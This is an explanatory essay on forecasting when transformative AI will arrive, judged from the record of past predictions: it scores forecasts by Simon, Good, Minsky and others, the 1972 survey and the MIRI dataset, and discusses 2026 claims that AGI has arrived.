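# Forecasting when transformative AI will arrive from the track record of early predictions in new technical fields

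## The question and the two kinds of historical record

People have forecast human-level artificial intelligence for about as long as the field has existed. Some of the researchers who founded it in the 1950s and 1960s expected it within a couple of decades, and those dates passed without it. Researchers, company executives and commentators are naming dates again, some of them soon. In November 2026 the blogger thezvi wrote in *Quickly, There's No Time* that there was a substantial but less than even chance that a laboratory would build a system in 2027 that could completely automate AI research. How much should the early forecasters' mistakes lower our confidence in a forecast like this?

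No single correction, such as adding a few decades, suits every forecast about AI. The failed forecasts of the 1960s named an end point decades away and expected it too soon. But Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored more recent forecasts against the previous 18 months of progress and found that nearly everyone had expected too little. Superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts, were among the furthest off. These forecasts covered only a year or two, so the finding doesn't contradict the failures of the 1960s.

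In 2016, for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy Project, Luke Muehlhauser also asked whether today's forecasters should correct for patterns in earlier predictions. He was left very uncertain. His 70 percent confidence interval for the time until transformative AI arrives ran from 10 to 120 years, and he called even that range unstable.

### What the dates refer to

Transformative AI is AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human. Most expert surveys use the term high-level or human-level machine intelligence (HLMI) for AI that matches humans across tasks, but their definitions differ. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked about a system that could do the work of most professions at least as well as an ordinary person. AI Impacts, a research group that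 has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, asks about machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, which is a much higher bar.

Muehlhauser tried to make Müller and Bostrom's definition precise. In his version, an HLMI can do 95 percent of the occupations that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics lists, perform each at least as well as the median paid worker, learn the job in six months or less, and cost no more than 10,000 times as much as that worker. Someone who cares about the job market might prefer other thresholds, such as 70 percent of occupations, twelve months of training and human-level cost. Forecasters rarely define what they are predicting this precisely, and Muehlhauser concluded that he couldn't tell how to combine their dates because they might have been predicting radically different things.

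The newest AI Impacts survey, conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026, suggests how far the definition can move a date. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the analysis covered 1,580 researchers, and the even-odds year for HLMI was 2042. A second question, about when machines could take over every occupation, went to different participants and produced 2098. The 56-year gap is strange, because an occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, and a machine that does every task better and more cheaply ought to be able to do the bundle. AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large but suspects that the definitions and phrasing both contribute. The gap was also large in the 2023 round, when the dates were 2047 and 2116. Neither date deserves much weight alone, because the response rate was about 10 percent and researchers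 at the leading companies were probably underrepresented. The gap is the more useful finding, because the survey assigned the questions at random, so differences between the two groups are unlikely to explain it.

Some of the confusion about when transformative AI will arrive arises because forecasters are predicting different events. In the RAND study *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) distinguish when a capability first exists, usually inside the company that built it, from when people use it widely and when it measurably changes productivity, labour markets or security. Computer scientists mostly forecast when the capability will exist, and economists mostly forecast its effects. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major labour impact until 2045 may both turn out to be right.

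### Whether AGI has already arrived

Since September 2026, forecasters have had to deal with claims that the event they are trying to predict has already happened. OpenAI presented its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing by welcoming his audience to the AGI era. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that the company's launch materials made no such formal claim. When reporters asked whether this was an official declaration, Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, took this phrase as a sign that AGI is now a marketing term. Three days later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote that AGI had arrived. Neither man gave a definition or a test, an omission that the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims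 of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points out.

The result people cited most came from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that tests whether an AI agent can work out the rules and goal of an unfamiliar game-like environment without instructions. Human testers solve essentially all of the environments. Astra scored 99.9 percent with a setup that let it keep its own reasoning from one move to the next, and 62.7 percent on the standard setup, which removes that memory so that models from different companies compete on equal terms. People remember what they have just tried, so the higher figure is a reasonable measure of what Astra can do on this test. Neither figure shows much about how general its abilities are. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, said that closed, deterministic puzzles don't capture the open-ended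 complexity of the real world.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the current approach to AI, objected more broadly that Astra might meet one or two of the ten criteria for AGI he had drawn up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, as Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* (2026) reports. Other researchers needn't accept those criteria, but OpenAI can hardly reject the definition in its own charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". On two benchmarks that come close to testing this, Astra scored 59.3 percent on realistic office tasks and 41.4 percent on automating multi-step workflows. These scores don't support the claim, but they are only weak evidence against it, because a benchmark percentage doesn't convert into a share of the economy's work.

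Researchers disagree about how close AGI is. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports the results of an early October poll by the publication Cybernews of 103 people who had published on AI or contributed to such papers. The poll defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks, including tasks outside its original training, at least as well as a well-trained person. Of the respondents, 22.3 percent said that AGI already exists and another 24.3 percent expected it within two years, but 52.4 percent thought that reaching it requires a fundamental discovery. The sample is small, but the fifth who said AGI already exists are too many to dismiss as a fringe.

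The argument has continued with newer models. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick asked whether Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 matches most human experts at most intellectual work that a person can do on a computer. In November he answered "almost", and he pointed out that this deliberately narrow standard leaves out physical work, dealing with people and most actual jobs. Elon Musk went further on 22 November, declaring that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, had arrived. He was reacting to an AI-assisted proof of a famous mathematical conjecture. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) notes that he named no model and offered no specific evidence. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, quoted in NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026), replied that no car yet drives itself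 in all conditions, though most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours of practice, and that no robot comes close to what an untrained eight-year-old can do.

LeCun's examples show that HLMI as AI Impacts defines it has not arrived, because that definition requires a machine to beat people at every task, and a single counterexample rules it out. They don't rule out AGI under every definition, since many definitions cover only cognitive work. Muehlhauser's 95 percent of occupations also includes a great deal of manual and face-to-face work, which nobody in this dispute has shown a system doing. Brockman and Huang were talking about what a model can do, whereas transformative AI requires a change in the economy on the scale of the industrial revolution. So as of December 2026 it is sensible to treat HLMI and transformative AI as still to come. Whether AGI has arrived depends on the speaker's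 definition, and under the narrowest ones it is now hard to say either way.

The choice of definition affects how anyone scores old forecasts. In 2016 Muehlhauser wrote that he could confidently predict no HLMI within ten years. Those ten years have passed, and he was right by his own definition. Someone who had predicted "AGI by 2026" without defining the term would be right by Brockman's usage and wrong by Marcus's.

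### Prediction record and solution record

A forecaster can draw on two kinds of historical record. The prediction record is what forecasters said would happen and when, compared with what actually happened. The solution record is how long problems of a given kind took to solve, regardless of what anyone had predicted.

The Riemann hypothesis, the conjecture that prompted Musk's post, shows the difference. It is a pure mathematics problem about how the prime numbers are distributed. Bernhard Riemann posed it in 1859, and in 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made it one of seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth a million dollars. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof that he had found with the company's model Claude and written in Lean, a language in which software can check every step. The organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical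 library certified the proof a day later, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran his own check of all 175,187 files and found no errors. No human yet fully understands the argument, and the Clay Institute has not decided about the prize. The arithmetic below counts the problem as solved.

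The solution record then contains a waiting time, either 167 years from Riemann's paper or 26 years from the prize. The choice of starting date is a judgement, and here it changes the answer more than sixfold. The waiting time doesn't depend on anyone having made a forecast, and a person with no opinion about mathematics could use a collection of such times to guess how long another problem will take.

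An entry in the prediction record needs a dated forecast. Suppose a mathematician had said in 2000 that a proof would come in 2013. She expected a wait of 13 years, but the true wait was 26, so her estimate was too short by a factor of two. If many forecasts about such problems turned out to be too short by about that factor, then a colleague who now expects another open problem to take ten years should perhaps expect twenty. The prediction record can only correct an existing forecast in this way, but the solution record can be used to make one.

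Each record has a weakness. Errors in the prediction record reflect the forecasters as much as the problem, and forecasters learn. In his companion study of past AI forecasts, Muehlhauser thinks, from his reading of the field's history, that few experts after about 1973 spoke of HLMI as a medium-term prospect, partly because they remembered the earlier failures. A correction that would have suited the optimists of 1960 may therefore be wrong for their successors. The solution record is weakened by how its cases were chosen. The Clay Institute picked problems that were already famous for resisting solution, so their waiting times are weak evidence about ordinary research questions.

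### Working terms

A reference class is the set of past cases to which a forecaster compares a new one, and the base rate is how often, or how fast, an outcome occurred in that class. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports one earlier solution among the seven prize problems, the Poincaré conjecture. If those problems are the reference class, the base rate before Alpöge's announcement was one in seven over 26 years, or 14 percent. Counting the Riemann hypothesis raises it to two in seven, or 29 percent. OpenAI also claimed in September to have resolved a version of a third problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, and counting that too would raise the rate to 43 percent. With so few cases, the base rate can triple within a few months, so it is weak evidence for a forecast.

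The problems that remain open are censored cases, meaning that only a minimum waiting time is known. Each has gone unsolved for at least 26 years since the Clay Institute listed it. A forecaster who averages only the solved problems leaves out the slowest ones and gets an estimate that is too short. Treating the open problems as if they had taken exactly 26 years also makes the estimate too short, but by less. HLMI is also a censored case, with a wait of 70 years so far, counting from the 1956 Dartmouth conference where researchers launched AI as a field.

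The usual measure of a forecaster's error is the ratio of the actual wait to the predicted wait. A ratio above 1 means that the forecast was too early. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines able to design better machines would set off an explosive development in science by 1978, 16 years later. By 2026, 64 years had passed, so his ratio is at least 4, and it will keep rising until the event happens. If Musk's post is literally true, the event has already happened and the ratio stays at 4.

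Forecasting from similar past cases is called taking the outside view, and forecasting from the details of the case at hand is called taking the inside view. Sarma and colleagues discuss the example of American factories, where productivity gains across the sector followed two to four decades after the first adoption of electricity. If the same lag applied to AI, counting from the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022, comparable gains would arrive between about 2042 and 2062. This outside view rests on a single past case. The inside view gives reasons to expect a shorter lag: companies can distribute software almost instantly, ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, and capable systems might help with their own deployment. It is hard to say how much shorter, because reorganising a factory or a hospital around a new technology takes years, even if signing up for a chatbot takes a minute.

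A forecaster using this evidence first checks what earlier forecasters actually predicted, in AI and in other technical fields, and measures how far off they were. They then choose comparable problems and turn the waiting times, including those for problems that are still unsolved, into a probability for each year. Finally, they adjust that probability up or down using evidence about current AI systems.

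## Checking what early AI researchers predicted

To score an old prediction, a forecaster needs its exact wording, its date, the event it describes, the deadline and the outcome. Collections of famous quotations usually give only the wording and the date, and sometimes they cut the wording short.

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that in ten years most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of qualitative statements about the properties of such programs, as Burck reports in *Will the computer outwit man* (*Fortune*, 1964). That prediction failed. The version in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) ends at "or of qualitative statements". With that wording, the prediction could hardly have been wrong, since many psychologists already stated their theories qualitatively.

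### The Dartmouth proposal

In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) wanted ten people to spend two months of 1956 trying to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems that only humans could then solve, and improve themselves. The four proposers claimed only that "a significant advance can be made in one or more of these problems", though it is easy to remember the proposal as a promise to build a thinking machine in one summer. A good result on a single problem would have been enough to meet their claim, and they didn't define "significant".

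The Dartmouth proposal is almost impossible to score. According to Muehlhauser's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts* (2016), John McCarthy felt the summer project had fallen short, and in 2006 he attributed this mainly to AI being harder than the organisers had thought. His private hopes were apparently higher than anything he had put in writing. A scorer can count those hopes as evidence of optimism but can't calculate a ratio from them.

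The proposers' claim about computers is easier to assess. They thought that existing machines might be too slow to simulate many higher functions of the brain, but that the major obstacle was people's inability to write good enough programs. In 1961 Marvin Minsky still thought it possible, though unlikely, that an IBM 704 with more memory could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas. Muehlhauser notes that a Samsung Galaxy S6 phone is 2.9 million times faster than a 704. Nobody can rule out that a clever enough program could make a 704 that intelligent, but the AI systems of 2026 need far more computing power than the phone has, so the proposers probably misjudged how much of the problem was left. If they believed that the hardware was nearly good enough and only the programs were missing, a couple of decades would have looked like plenty of time.

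### Simon's predictions

Simon's 1957 predictions are unusually easy to date. He made them in a speech on 14 November 1957, at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America, and allowed ten years, so the deadline was November 1967. *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958) is the published version of the speech. Besides the prediction about psychology, he said that a computer would be the world's chess champion unless the rules barred it, a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.

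The chess prediction is the only one with a clear outcome. In 1964, with three years to go, Simon told Burck that he stood by his forecast, although no program could yet play much better than an advanced novice. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in a six-game match in 1997, almost 40 years after the speech, so the wait was about four times as long as predicted. At least one person claims, in a recollection on Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*, to have seen the error coming. He says that he had read about the program behind the prediction and laughed, because he knew too much about chess. He also dates the speech to 1956, a year early. The mistake is small, but a sceptical letter from 1957 would be better evidence than a memory of having been sceptical.

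The outcomes for mathematics and music depend on the scorer's standards. By 1956 Simon, Newell and J. C. Shaw had a program that proved theorems in logic. At least one of its proofs was more elegant than Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead's, but the theorems were already known. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Claude helped to find in November 2026 is certainly important. Counting it as the first success gives a wait of 69 years and a ratio of about 7. A stricter scorer could object that Riemann thought of the statement himself and that a mathematician worked with the model. For music, Simon never said how many critics had to approve. A competent judge had told him that the compositions of a computer at the University of Illinois were aesthetically interesting, but Burck wrote in 1964 that hearing them repeatedly tended to exasperate people.

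In an email exchange the year after Deep Blue's victory, Simon called his four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again in the same position (Rapaport and Simon, 1998, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*). This is defensible if a forecaster only has to name things that machines will eventually do. But correcting today's forecasts requires scoring the dates of past ones, and Simon's date for chess, the easiest to check, was wrong by a factor of four.

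In 1960 Simon made his most quoted prediction, that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". He was discussing comparative advantage, the economic principle that each worker or machine should do the work at which it is relatively most productive. Suppose a machine can do bookkeeping for a hundredth of what a person costs and nursing for half. If there aren't enough machines for everything, their owners will use them for bookkeeping, and people will go on nursing even though the machine is cheaper at both. Simon expected that in 1980 people would still do some manual work in rough surroundings, operate equipment such as earth movers, solve some unstructured problems and provide many face-to-face services.

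Muehlhauser thinks this passage makes it unclear whether Simon was predicting anything like HLMI. The passage does show that Simon didn't expect mass unemployment, and his list of surviving jobs matches 1980 rather well. But people can have a comparative advantage in some jobs even if machines are better at all of them, so the passage is consistent with his claim about what machines would be able to do, which was false in 1980. It is fair to score the sentence as a failed forecast of what machines would be able to do by 1980, but not as a failed forecast that they would replace everyone.

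### Good's changing dates

I. J. Good, the mathematician whose 1978 forecast appeared in the previous section, named several dates. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), he guessed that a "really useful" artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half. That gives a range of about 13 to 30 years, or 1972 to 1989. The guess applied only if someone built the brain within a hundred years, which he considered more likely than not.

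Good's forecast applied only if a really useful artificial brain was developed by 2059, which affects how to interpret the miss. Suppose he gave a 60 percent chance to success by then and, if it came, a 70 percent chance to the years from 1972 to 1989. He stated neither number, but on these assumptions his overall probability for those years was only 0.6 × 0.7 = 42 percent, so he wouldn't have been astonished to see them pass without success. His date was far too early if such a brain arrives by 2059, but if none does, his forecast can't be marked wrong because its condition wasn't met.

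Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, replaced the range with a single year, 1978, which he offered "for what it is worth". He also described an alternative in which machines might prove merely "fantastically useful" for retrieving information and for other work that needs only a little intelligence. They would translate languages and write music and poetry at great speed, though most of the results would seem uninspired by the standards of gifted people. This is a fair description of the chatbots of the early 2020s. Good thought it more likely than not that machine intelligence would not be limited in this way, so 1978 remains his forecast, and it failed. But a list that gives only the date omits his description of the alternative, which is the part of the paper that has held up best.

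Good (1966) was more careful in a monograph he first drafted in 1963. He thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses any human intellectually, before the end of the twentieth century. A single failure is weak evidence against a probability only slightly above one half. In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) expected such a machine within a few decades, and Muehlhauser found a more exact date in the paper of about 1994, give or take ten years. In the 11 years from 1959 to 1970, Good's central date moved 15 years later, from about 1979 to about 1994.

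### Minsky and the *Life* article

Minsky mixed confident forecasts with remarks that nobody could prove wrong. In 1961, when he was 33, he said that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within our lifetime. He died in 2016 without seeing this happen, but by saying "may" he had committed himself to very little. In 1964 he gave Burck a forecast that no outcome would have contradicted. He said that in ten years "we may have something with which we can carry on a reasonable conversation", in five with hard work, and perhaps never if researchers loafed.

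In 1967 he was much clearer. He wrote that he was convinced that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" and the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, the deadline fell between 1992 and 1997, and the prediction failed.

The most extreme forecast attributed to Minsky comes from a 1970 article in *Life* magazine about Shakey, a robot at Stanford. The journalist, Brad Darrach, quoted him as saying that in three to eight years there would be a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being". Minsky vehemently denied saying this and wrote a long rebuttal. Muehlhauser gives good reasons to distrust Darrach, who misspelled the robot's name and called Alan Turing "Ronald". Darrach also wrote that Shakey could travel about the moon for months at a time, when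 it could barely get down a straight corridor. Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, said the team never demonstrated anything for him because they were changing computer systems during his visit. Raphael also said that many of the quotations were imaginary or out of context.

Minsky's later account isn't fully reliable either. In an interview published in 1997, he said he had agreed with McCarthy, who expected that an intelligent system would take "from four to four hundred years" if researchers worked really hard. Muehlhauser could find no record of Minsky endorsing such a range before 1981. We therefore don't know what Minsky expected in 1970, but the signed statement of 1967 is enough to place him among the optimists.

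The table lists the main dated forecasts, with recent claims that AGI or superintelligence has arrived treated as unproven. Anyone scoring the forecasts who accepts those claims can read "at least" as "about".

| Forecast | Event | Deadline | Outcome by December 2026 | Actual wait divided by predicted wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1957 | A computer is world chess champion | 1967 | A computer beat the champion in 1997 | About 4 |
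| Good, 1959 | A really useful artificial brain | About 1979, if it comes by 2059 | Not yet | At least 3.4 if the condition holds |
| Simon, 1960 | Machines can do any human work | 1980 | Not yet | At least 3.3 |
| Good, 1962 | Machines set off explosive progress in science | 1978 | Not yet | At least 4 |
| Good, mid-1960s | An ultraintelligent machine, more likely than not | 2000 | Not yet | At least 1.7 |
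| Minsky, 1967 | The problem of AI is substantially solved | 1992 to 1997 | Not yet | At least 2 |
| Good, 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | About 1994 | Not yet | At least 2.3 |
| *Life*, 1970, disputed | A machine with average human intelligence | 1973 to 1978 | Not yet | At least 7 |

The *Life* quotation has by far the highest ratio and the weakest evidence behind it. Including it without checking makes the early researchers look considerably worse than their own publications do. Good's four surviving forecasts are one man's changing opinion, so they are much weaker evidence than four forecasts by different people.

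### The cautious researchers

Other researchers were more careful, though some made predictions so broad that they could almost not be wrong. In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider wanted engineers to build computers that would work in partnership with people. His paper *Man-Computer Symbiosis* pointed out that some systems had started out as fully automatic and ended up needing human operators. In a passage that Muehlhauser quotes, Licklider cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines wouldn't do much militarily significant thinking on their own until 1980. This left about five years to develop the partnership and 15 years to use it, but he added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500". Machines would therefore start doing this kind of thinking on their own somewhere between 1975 and 2465. That range is of little use to someone who wants a date, but it was enough for Licklider's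 purpose, since even the shortest period justified building the partnership.

McCarthy's best-known estimate has the same weakness. In 1977 he said that progress would need conceptual breakthroughs, "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", and would take "five to 500 years". Nobody can prove this wrong before 2477. He also didn't say how likely he thought different parts of the range were, so it fits both a pessimistic forecast and one that might turn out to be almost exactly right. If he thought every year was equally likely, his midpoint was about 250 years away, in 2229 or 2230. If he thought a wait of 5 to 50 years was as likely as one of 50 to 500, it was 50 years away, in 2027.

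Muehlhauser couldn't trace McCarthy's range back further than 1977, by which time the early predictions had begun to fail. That makes it weak evidence for the claim, sometimes made, that the founders were never as optimistic as their critics say. Muehlhauser also found a later report that when McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963, his goal was a fully intelligent machine within a decade. The report is second-hand, so it doesn't belong in the table, but together with McCarthy's disappointment about Dartmouth, it suggests that experience made him cautious.

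Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory and one of the four Dartmouth proposers, was cautious much earlier. In 1961 he said that tasks such as recognising patterns and translating languages might require a different type of computer, in which groups of components do the work together and no single component has an easily described function. Modern neural networks have this property, though they run on ordinary digital hardware. Two years later he wrote that good translation would require machines to have some notion of meaning, and that the day when machines might take over was "a long way in the future". He was right about the difficulty and partly right about the reason for it, but his forecast has no ratio because he named no year.

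Sceptics could also be wrong about dates. Burck describes Arthur Samuel, who taught a computer to beat him at checkers, as close to the centre of opinion. Samuel insisted that machines could do nothing until people showed them how, and he thought it absurdly unlikely that anyone would build a reasonable copy of the brain. But he also thought that in about 20 years business people might discuss tasks with computers almost as they did with employees. That would have been around 1984, and ChatGPT didn't appear until 2022.

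The most substantial critic was the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. In "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence", a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, he attacked the assumption that researchers could reproduce human intelligence by writing explicit rules for manipulating symbols. Muehlhauser expected the report to be weak, but after reading it concluded that Dreyfus had been largely right about the methods of the 1960s, and for roughly the right reasons. AI researchers hardly responded, and those who did often misrepresented him.

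Dreyfus was wrong to write that certain things were impossible for a "digital computer", though elsewhere in his report he made clear that he meant one running hand-written symbolic rules. Taken literally, his claim ruled out far too much, because programmers could also get a digital computer to learn from examples, and that approach produced the systems that now hold conversations and translate well. Even on the charitable reading, his criticism of one method didn't show how long it would take to find a better one. A forecaster in 1965 could therefore have used his arguments to reject Simon's dates but not to choose new ones.

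It is hard to say whether a careful outsider would have seen through the optimism at the time. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs who admitted that he was no expert on computers, argued with McCarthy and Minsky at a panel in 1961 and remained unconvinced. When Minsky said he would bet that an IBM 704 could eventually read handwriting faster than a human, Pierce replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" Muehlhauser guesses that he might have shared the optimism after fewer than 15 hours of study and conversations with mostly optimistic experts. He thinks he would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce after more than 40 hours. He wrote this knowing how the predictions had turned out, so he may be overestimating how well he would have judged them.

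### The 1972 survey

The famous quotations come from prominent people who were willing to name a date. The vast majority of early AI publications contained nothing about how fast the field would advance. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) uses the Dartmouth conference and Dreyfus's criticism as two of its five case studies, and concludes that experts are generally overconfident. But it deliberately covers famous cases, and most researchers, who published no predictions, may have had different expectations.

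A survey from 1972 gives some idea of what the wider field thought. Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, reported when 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence expected computing systems to have adult human-level intelligence. According to Muehlhauser, 27 percent answered 20 years or less, 32 percent answered 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent answered more than 50. The figures add up to 101 because of rounding.

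The first deadline passed in 1992 and the second in 2022, so about 59 percent of the respondents, or roughly 40 people, were too early. That holds even if Greg Brockman and Jensen Huang were right to announce the arrival of AGI in September 2026, which was 54 years after the survey. The 42 percent who chose "more than 50 years" have been right so far, but that answer has no upper limit, so it covers both a respondent who expected human-level AI in 2025 and one who thought it would take a thousand years.

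The respondents as a group were less optimistic than their famous colleagues. If the answers between 20 and 50 years were spread evenly, the median respondent expected a wait of about 42 years, until 2014. The ratio for that respondent is at least 1.3, compared with 3.3 or more for Simon in 1960 and Good in 1962. Part of the difference comes from timing, because the field had had some disappointments by 1972, and the same people might have given earlier dates in 1960. Also, a person who predicts a long wait can't yet have a high ratio, however wrong the prediction proves to be. Even so, "more than 50 years" was the most common of the three answers, although people now remember the field at that time as convinced that success was near.

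Michie's respondents don't seem to have been asked how confident they were, so nobody knows whether those who answered 20 years were confident or only guessing. Muehlhauser knew of no other expert survey on human-level AI conducted before 2005. In *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*, Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973) questioned AI experts about specific future products and described machines as "still remote" from intelligence comparable in complexity to human thought, which fits the more cautious half of Michie's sample.

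### Whether AI has always been overhyped

Muehlhauser read histories of AI and traced many predictions to their original sources to test a common argument against short forecasts, that people have always overhyped AI. He concluded that hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973. Some researchers at the time believed that understanding great chess play would mean understanding the core of human intelligence. Many also expected to learn how people think within a few years. These beliefs made human-level AI within a couple of decades seem reasonable, but both were wrong.

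The histories disagree about exactly when optimism about AI faded. In 1966 an advisory committee reported no prospect of useful machine translation of scientific text, and the US government cancelled its funding for translation projects. Around 1973 the US defence research agency cut its AI budget, and the British government ended support for AI research at all but two universities after a critical report by James Lighthill. One historian nevertheless dates the start of a boom to 1975. But the accounts Muehlhauser read agree that by the early to mid-1970s most AI researchers had begun to realise how hard human-level AI would be.

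Most of the enthusiasm in the AI boom of the 1980s was for expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's knowledge to one narrow task, rather than for transformative AI. One of the systems companies bought, R1, configured computer orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation and by 1986 was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. At a panel in 1984, senior researchers warned against the boom and coined the term "AI winter" for the disappointment they feared if expectations rose too high.

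Muehlhauser's other evidence is that a collection of published forecasts contained only three individual predictions of human-level AI between 1971 and 1992. Two came from the roboticist Hans Moravec and one from the AI scientist David Waltz. All three extrapolated the growth of computing power and had little to do with expert systems. The count is certainly too low. Ray Solomonoff, who had attended the Dartmouth conference, estimated dates for six milestones in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), the last being machines well beyond the capacity of a single human. The Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan that Japan announced in 1981, also aimed at "intelligent computers", which suggests that ambitions in the 1980s weren't always narrow. Muehlhauser called the evidence mixed. But even several more forecasts like Solomonoff's wouldn't make the 1980s resemble the 1960s,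 when some of the field's most prominent people promised general intelligence within a couple of decades.

So the claim that AI has always been overhyped is too broad. Simon, Good and Minsky expected human-level AI much too soon. Most of Michie's respondents also expected it too soon, though by a smaller factor so far, and Shannon and Pierce didn't share the optimism. Investors who lost money on expert systems in the 1980s can fairly complain about hype, but their losses are evidence about how people value early commercial products, not about how they predict when human-level AI will arrive.

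The record of early AI predictions contains one main episode, in which a small group of researchers who knew one another shared the same mistaken beliefs about chess, the mind and the computers of their day. This is a good reason to distrust a forecast that depends on a few enthusiastic founders, but a much weaker reason to add decades to every new forecast. The case for adding decades would be stronger if researchers had made the same mistake independently in every decade since the 1950s, because we could then reasonably expect them to be making it again.

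## Measuring the errors in AI timeline predictions

A few famous forecasts can show that some early researchers were far too optimistic, but finding out how forecasters usually go wrong takes a larger collection that includes obscure predictions. The best-known collection dates from 2012, when the Singularity Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), paid Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter to search the literature. They found 257 predictions about AI going back to 1950. Only 95 gave a date for human-level AI, or something close enough to a date to use.

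*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) concluded from these 95 predictions that experts contradict one another, that their predictions look just like those of non-experts, and that both groups most often put AI 15 to 25 years away. The comparison between experts and non-experts turned out to rest on a misread spreadsheet column.

### How the dataset was built

Stuart Armstrong turned each prediction into a single year. If someone gave a range, he took its midpoint. If someone gave a year with a 50 percent chance, he used that year. For a survey, he used the median respondent's year. Some people had predicted only a machine slightly below human level, or one far above it. He left their dates unchanged because there were about as many of one kind as the other.

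Under these rules, a prediction of AI "within about 100 years" can be dated 50 years earlier than one of AI "in about 100 years", although the two probably mean much the same thing. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* gives this example and uses a different method. It records the earliest year by which a statement implies that AI is more likely than not, and the latest year by which it implies that AI is less likely than not. "AI will arrive in about 2045" gives 2045 for both, but "AI will not be here by 2080" gives only the second, 2080. The medians were 2037 for the first and 2033 for the second, compared with 2030 under Armstrong's rules, so the choice of method matters much less for the whole dataset than for a single entry.

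AI Impacts also cut the dataset from 95 entries to 65. It removed survey medians, duplicates, predictions that weren't about general AI, and repeat predictions by the same person less than ten years apart, and it added a few missing predictions. Under Armstrong's rules, the median stayed at 2030, while the mean moved from 2040 to 2046. The mean is nearly useless because a few people named very distant years. One of them was Armstrong, who predicted in 2007 that AI would arrive in 2207. When he released the data, he wrote in *AI timeline prediction data* that he counted this as a non-expert prediction and no longer stood by it.

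Even 95 predictions are a small sample. By 2018, AI Impacts knew of around 1,300 public predictions of human-level AI, according to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). The sample is also not very diverse, since Muehlhauser found that about 70 percent of the individual forecasts came from the earliest AI scientists, a tight-knit group of futurists that emerged in the 1990s, or people whom Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Members of such groups read and talk to one another, so the dataset contains far fewer independent opinions than entries.

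Most of the predictions can't be scored yet, which is a more basic limitation. By 2012 only 15 of the 95 had failed, and none had come true. Armstrong and Sotala therefore had to look for indirect signs of unreliability, such as disagreement, and they found that expert predictions were commonly 50 years apart. If two people's dates for the same event are 50 years apart, at least one of them is wrong by 25 years or more. Some of these people were probably predicting different events, which would make the disagreement less serious than it looks. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) points out that the middle of the distribution may still be informative even if most individual dates are badly wrong.

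### The misread column

In the original analysis, 21 of 62 expert predictions (34 percent) and 13 of 33 non-expert predictions (39 percent) placed the arrival of AI 16 to 25 years in the future. This similarity seemed to show that expertise did not improve the predictions.

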